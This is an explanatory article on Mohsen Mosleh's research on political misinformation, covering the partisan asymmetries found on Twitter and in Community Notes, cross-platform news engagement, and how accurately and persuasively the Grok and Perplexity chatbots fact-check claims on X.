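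The earlier studies assessed users by the links they shared, but most posts contain no link, and people share only a small part of what they see. In *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, Mosleh and Rand (2022) instead estimated how many false claims users were likely to see from "elites", meaning public figures and organisations.

Mosleh and Rand began with PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation that rates statements on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They turned these ratings into numbers from 1 to 0, averaged them for each elite and subtracted the average from 1 to get a falsity score. For example, a politician with one statement rated True (1), one Half True (0.6) and one False (0.2) has an average of 0.6 and so a falsity score of 0.4.

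Mosleh and Rand calculated falsity scores for 816 elites who had Twitter accounts and at least three fact-checks each. A user's exposure score is the average falsity score of the elites the user follows, with more weight on those who tweet more. They tested the measure on 5,000 users drawn at random from the 38 million who followed at least three of these elites.

Users with higher exposure scores shared news from less trustworthy outlets. The exposure score accounted for 53% of the variation in users' news-quality scores when professional fact-checkers rated the outlets, and 29% when a politically balanced group of ordinary Americans did. Users with higher exposure scores also wrote more toxic posts and expressed more moral outrage.

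Conservative users tended to have higher exposure scores. Once Mosleh and Rand accounted for exposure, ideology no longer predicted the quality of the news that users shared. But they estimated both ideology and exposure from the accounts each user followed, so the two measures are hard to separate. The result therefore may not mean that whom people follow matters more than their politics.

More extreme users had higher exposure among both liberals and conservatives, but the association was about five times as strong among conservatives. The difference was similar when the researchers estimated ideology from the news outlets people shared. The paper's original abstract wrongly stated that the association existed for conservatives but not for liberals. Three weeks after publication, Mosleh and Rand (2022) issued an *Author Correction* changing the sentence to say that the association is stronger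 for conservatives. The correction did not change any of the results.

The partisan difference also depends on PolitiFact's judgement. If its staff choose more false statements by Republicans to check, or rate Republicans' statements more harshly, conservatives' exposure scores will be too high. Mosleh and Rand accepted that such liberal bias could explain at least part of the difference. High exposure scores were also linked to news that the balanced group rated untrustworthy, which is somewhat reassuring, but this does not test PolitiFact's choice of statements. After he moved to Oxford, Mosleh returned to partisan differences in what people share.

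The exposure score is also only an estimate of what people see, because it leaves out posts that reach users through retweets or Twitter's recommendations and assumes that people read the accounts they follow. The study can't show whether following elites who make false claims leads people to share worse news, or whether people who already like such news choose to follow them. Mosleh and Rand released the scores and software for free so that other researchers could investigate such questions and substitute ratings from other fact-checkers.

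## What has Mosleh studied since moving to Oxford, and where does AI come in?

At Oxford, Mosleh first studied whether platforms treat political parties fairly, and later studied the AI chatbots that check facts on X. He initially used language models to classify users and news sites, then began studying the models themselves.

### Unequal suspensions and the charge of bias

In October 2024, the month he started at Oxford, Mosleh published *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* in *Nature* with Qi Yang, Tauhid Zaman, Pennycook and Rand. Critics had accused Twitter of political bias, often citing cases such as its suspension of Donald Trump. The researchers asked whether a difference in suspension rates is evidence of bias.

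Mosleh and his colleagues sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020, half of them #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. But the Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites (Mosleh, 2024, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*). This was true whether professional fact-checkers or politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites.

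A neutral rule can therefore produce unequal results. Suppose 40 of every 100 users in one group regularly share false news, and 10 of every 100 in another. A platform that suspends half of those users, regardless of their politics, will suspend 20 of every 100 people in the first group and 5 of every 100 in the second.

The researchers found similar links between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets, with data from 16 countries. However, they argued only that unequal suspensions do not prove bias, and accepted that Twitter might still have been biased. People who post election hashtags are also unusually political, and Rand cautioned that conservatives in general may not share more misinformation than liberals.

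### Who gets flagged on Community Notes

The *Nature* study relied on ratings of news sites that the researchers had chosen. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) instead used X users' judgements of individual posts, made through Community Notes. In this system, users write notes on misleading posts, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The researchers analysed 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024.

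| | Posts by Democrats | Posts by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 40% | 60% |
| Proposed notes that raters found helpful | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| Share of all helpful notes | 30% | 70% |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. People may propose a note simply because they dislike the author, so the researchers focused on helpful notes. For example, users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, but only 13 reached helpful status.

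The authors argued that fact-checkers' bias cannot explain this result, because fact-checkers did not make the judgements. They then tested two other explanations, the first being that Republicans might post more. In a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts, Democrats had posted more than Republicans, though the gap had narrowed since Elon Musk bought Twitter. The sample covered posts on every subject, so it does not show whether Republicans post more on the disputed topics that attract notes. It also does not show whether more people see Republicans' posts.

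The second explanation was that Democrats might write most of the notes. If so, the imbalance should be smaller among helpful notes than among proposed ones, because a note needs agreement across the political divide to be rated helpful. Instead, the imbalance grew. Republicans' posts received 1.5 times as many proposed notes as Democrats' posts, and 2.3 times as many helpful ones. This is good evidence against bias among writers, but weaker evidence against bias among raters, because that depends on X's algorithm successfully balancing the two sides.

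The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers identified each user's party. They used two methods based on the accounts a user follows, one of them from the 2022 exposure study. When the two disagreed or one was unavailable, they had the language model GPT-4o mini read the user's posts. The ratio was 1.7 using one of the two methods alone and 2.1 using the other.

*Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026), which Mosleh co-wrote later, interprets the result differently, citing it among the findings that raise doubts about whether Community Notes can be neutral. The 2025 paper's argument that Republicans really do share more misleading content depended on that neutrality, so the less neutral the system is, the less its notes can reveal about the two parties.

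### News on seven platforms

On the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast in March 2025, Mosleh said a big gap in the field was its focus on single platforms, mainly Twitter. That October, *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) compared seven platforms: X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. Mosleh collected and analysed the data, nearly 11 million posts linking to news sites, mostly from January 2024.

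Platforms where people shared more conservative news also had lower-quality news on average. News got more likes and reshares on platforms that matched its political leaning, and conservative news had no general advantage.

The effect of quality was more consistent. The researchers compared each user's posts with other posts by the same user, so differences in follower numbers could not explain the results. On all seven platforms, posts linking to lower-quality sites received more likes and reshares. Across the platforms, a user's links to the worst sites received about 7% more engagement than their links to the best. High-quality news still attracted far more engagement in total, because people shared much more of it.

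The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so ranking algorithms cannot fully explain it. The researchers suggested that users may prefer content that is novel, negative or moralising. However, the gap seems to come more from low engagement with well-known outlets such as *The New York Times* than from high engagement with the worst sites. The study left out Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, where researchers could not collect comparable data.

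### Who replies to a correction

The 2021 correction experiment measured what people shared after a stranger corrected them. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, which Mosleh published in 2025 with Martel, Eckles and Rand, examined what makes people respond to the correction itself. Its field experiment dates from around January 2020, long before he moved to Oxford.

As in the 2021 study, automated accounts replied to false political posts with fact-check links. The accounts appeared to belong to Democrats or Republicans, and some had followed the user and liked three of their posts the day before the correction. When the account favoured the user's own party, this earlier contact made users 6.6 percentage points more likely to respond, by replying to, liking or sharing the correction or by deleting the original post. Without the earlier contact, sharing the user's politics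 made no significant difference.

Much of the increase came from people who rejected the correction. Negative responses rose by 5.2 points, while positive responses rose by 1.4 points, which was not a significant increase. However, the data were too limited to show that the two effects differed.

The results are less clear for accounts from the opposing party. When these accounts followed users before trying to correct them, 18% of the corrections failed to arrive, compared with 4% to 6% in the other groups, probably because many users had blocked the accounts.

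In an Oxford comment piece that April, *How can we encourage engagement with online fact-checking?* (Mosleh, 2025), he advised people who correct others to "build a bit of rapport first". He wrote that small social ties help regardless of political alignment, which is a stronger claim than the field experiment supports. He also wrote that the study found no evidence that shared politics alone increased engagement. This was true of each experiment separately, but the researchers found a small effect when they combined two of their surveys. Based on an exploratory analysis, he warned that contact from the other side can put off strong partisans.

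In *Social Ties More Effective Than Shared Politics in Garnering Engagement* (Martel and Mosleh, 2025), Mosleh also argued that hostile replies are better than silence, because a conversation that begins with disagreement might eventually change someone's mind. The experiments did not test whether this happens.

### Asking Grok and Perplexity

Many X users now ask for fact-checks by tagging Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, or a bot run by the AI company Perplexity. The bot then replies publicly under the post. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests made to the two bots from February to September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events.

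An earlier version of the paper counted almost 1.4 million requests, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. Neither Indicator nor the later abstract explains the increase. The later count starts in February, while Indicator describes data from March onwards. But the earlier start could have added only requests to Perplexity, because Grok didn't join conversations on X until 7 March. Fact-checking requests make up 7.6% of interactions in both versions, which suggests that the researchers added more data rather than broadening their definition of such a request.

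*Asking Grok* gives a higher share. A language model classed 17.8% of its 169,137 exchanges with Grok as requests to verify something. The two figures are not directly comparable, because this sample included every language and covered less than three months. The researchers also found that 76.8% of users had asked Grok only once, and that Grok's replies usually reached few people.

People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to query posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. This fits the Community Notes result, but users chose which posts to query, so the queried posts are not a representative sample of what either party writes.

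*@Grok Is This True?* was still a preprint in March 2026, and its entry on Sciety, a preprint listing site, names no journal.

### How often the bots are right

When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. The other disagreements were milder.

To judge accuracy, the researchers compared the bots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so 64.0% is a more realistic standard than 100%.

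A sample of 100 posts gives only a rough estimate. If each post provided one independent verdict, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. Comparing people and bots on the same posts can be more precise, and the researchers found that both bots agreed with fact-checkers significantly less often than fact-checkers agreed with one another. But 100 posts are too few to compare performance across many topics or to measure rare but serious errors.

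The researchers also tested versions of Grok through its API, which lets programmers use a model directly. These versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and did not differ significantly from the human standard. The bot's weaker results may therefore come partly from how X runs it. However, with so few posts, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the API versions were as good as people. These results are for 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to how accurate the bots are now.

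Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a much larger test by other researchers, who compared 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models had to choose the exact rating from PolitiFact's six-step scale, so their scores can't be compared directly with Grok's and Perplexity's.

AI models are particularly weak at fact-checking breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reported problems in June 2025, during the period that Mosleh and his co-authors studied. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began questioning Grok, ChatGPT and several versions of Google's Gemini just before publishing its own articles, so the models could not repeat its verdicts. Full Fact found multiple errors and warned against relying on the models, especially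 for breaking news.

In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) also advised against trusting Grok on fast-moving stories, but noted research suggesting that it may be right more often than wrong overall. Indicator now uses the method from Mosleh's study to track which posts people ask Grok about most. These posts may be worth investigating even if Grok's answers are wrong.

### Whether AI changes people's minds

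Mosleh's most direct evidence on persuasion by language models comes from a survey experiment in the same study, in which 1,592 Americans saw fact-checks by the bots. Their beliefs became more accurate, by about as much as in earlier studies of professional fact-checks. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. A chatbot's reputation may therefore affect whether people accept a correct answer from it.

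Mosleh's colleagues ran the best-known experiments on AI persuasion. On the podcast, Mosleh said that generative AI would make misinformation more realistic, better targeted and more plentiful, but could also help with fact-checking on a large scale. He credited the second point to Tom Costello, Pennycook and Rand, whose 2024 study found that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

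Mosleh was not an author of that study, nor of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, though two of the latter's authors, Rand and Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute, worked with him on the 2026 paper about fact-checkers. The persuasion paper reports three experiments, with 76,977 participants in the UK, on conversations with 19 language models about political issues. Training models to persuade and instructing them in how to do it increased their persuasiveness more than using larger models or tailoring arguments to the individual did. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

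In Mosleh's experiment, by contrast, participants read fact-checks written by bots that users had asked to verify a claim. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that language models generally lead people towards the truth.

### Chatbots, volunteers and professional fact-checkers

Community Notes activity fell after Grok launched. In a working paper that Indicator also describes, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project activity without it. Over the next three months, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings were all below that projection. Renault, Mosleh and Rand also reported a substantial drop in proposed notes and suggested that chatbots may be replacing Community Notes, but said their data could not show that Grok was the cause.

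*Asking Grok* instead describes chatbots as an early complement to Community Notes. It found that Grok usually answered before a helpful note appeared, and that asking Grok about a post did not predict whether people would later try to correct it. This does not rule out an overall decline, because users who turn to Grok might write fewer notes on other posts. Other changes on X at the time could also explain some of the fall.

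AI now also writes some of the notes. Its share of helpful notes rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January 2026, according to Indicator. For their 2026 paper, Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers about this change and about Community Notes in general. One called Community Notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Many saw it as useful for simple claims but too slow for contentious ones. They thought AI could help draft notes and find existing fact-checks, but worried that it would invent sources or misunderstand local politics. Many wanted people to approve its notes before publication.

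Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts proposed a system in which AI would sort the posts that users report, volunteers would add quick context with AI's help, and professionals would investigate complex or high-stakes claims. The interviews show support for such a system among fact-checkers, whose jobs and authority are at stake, but they don't show how well it would work.

The proposal also depends on platforms paying for some of the professionals' work. On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Mosleh argued for a larger role for governments. He said they could work with fact-checking organisations, hold platforms accountable for content and require them to give researchers more data. He described the EU's Digital Services Act as a first step, but said independent researchers still did not have enough access.
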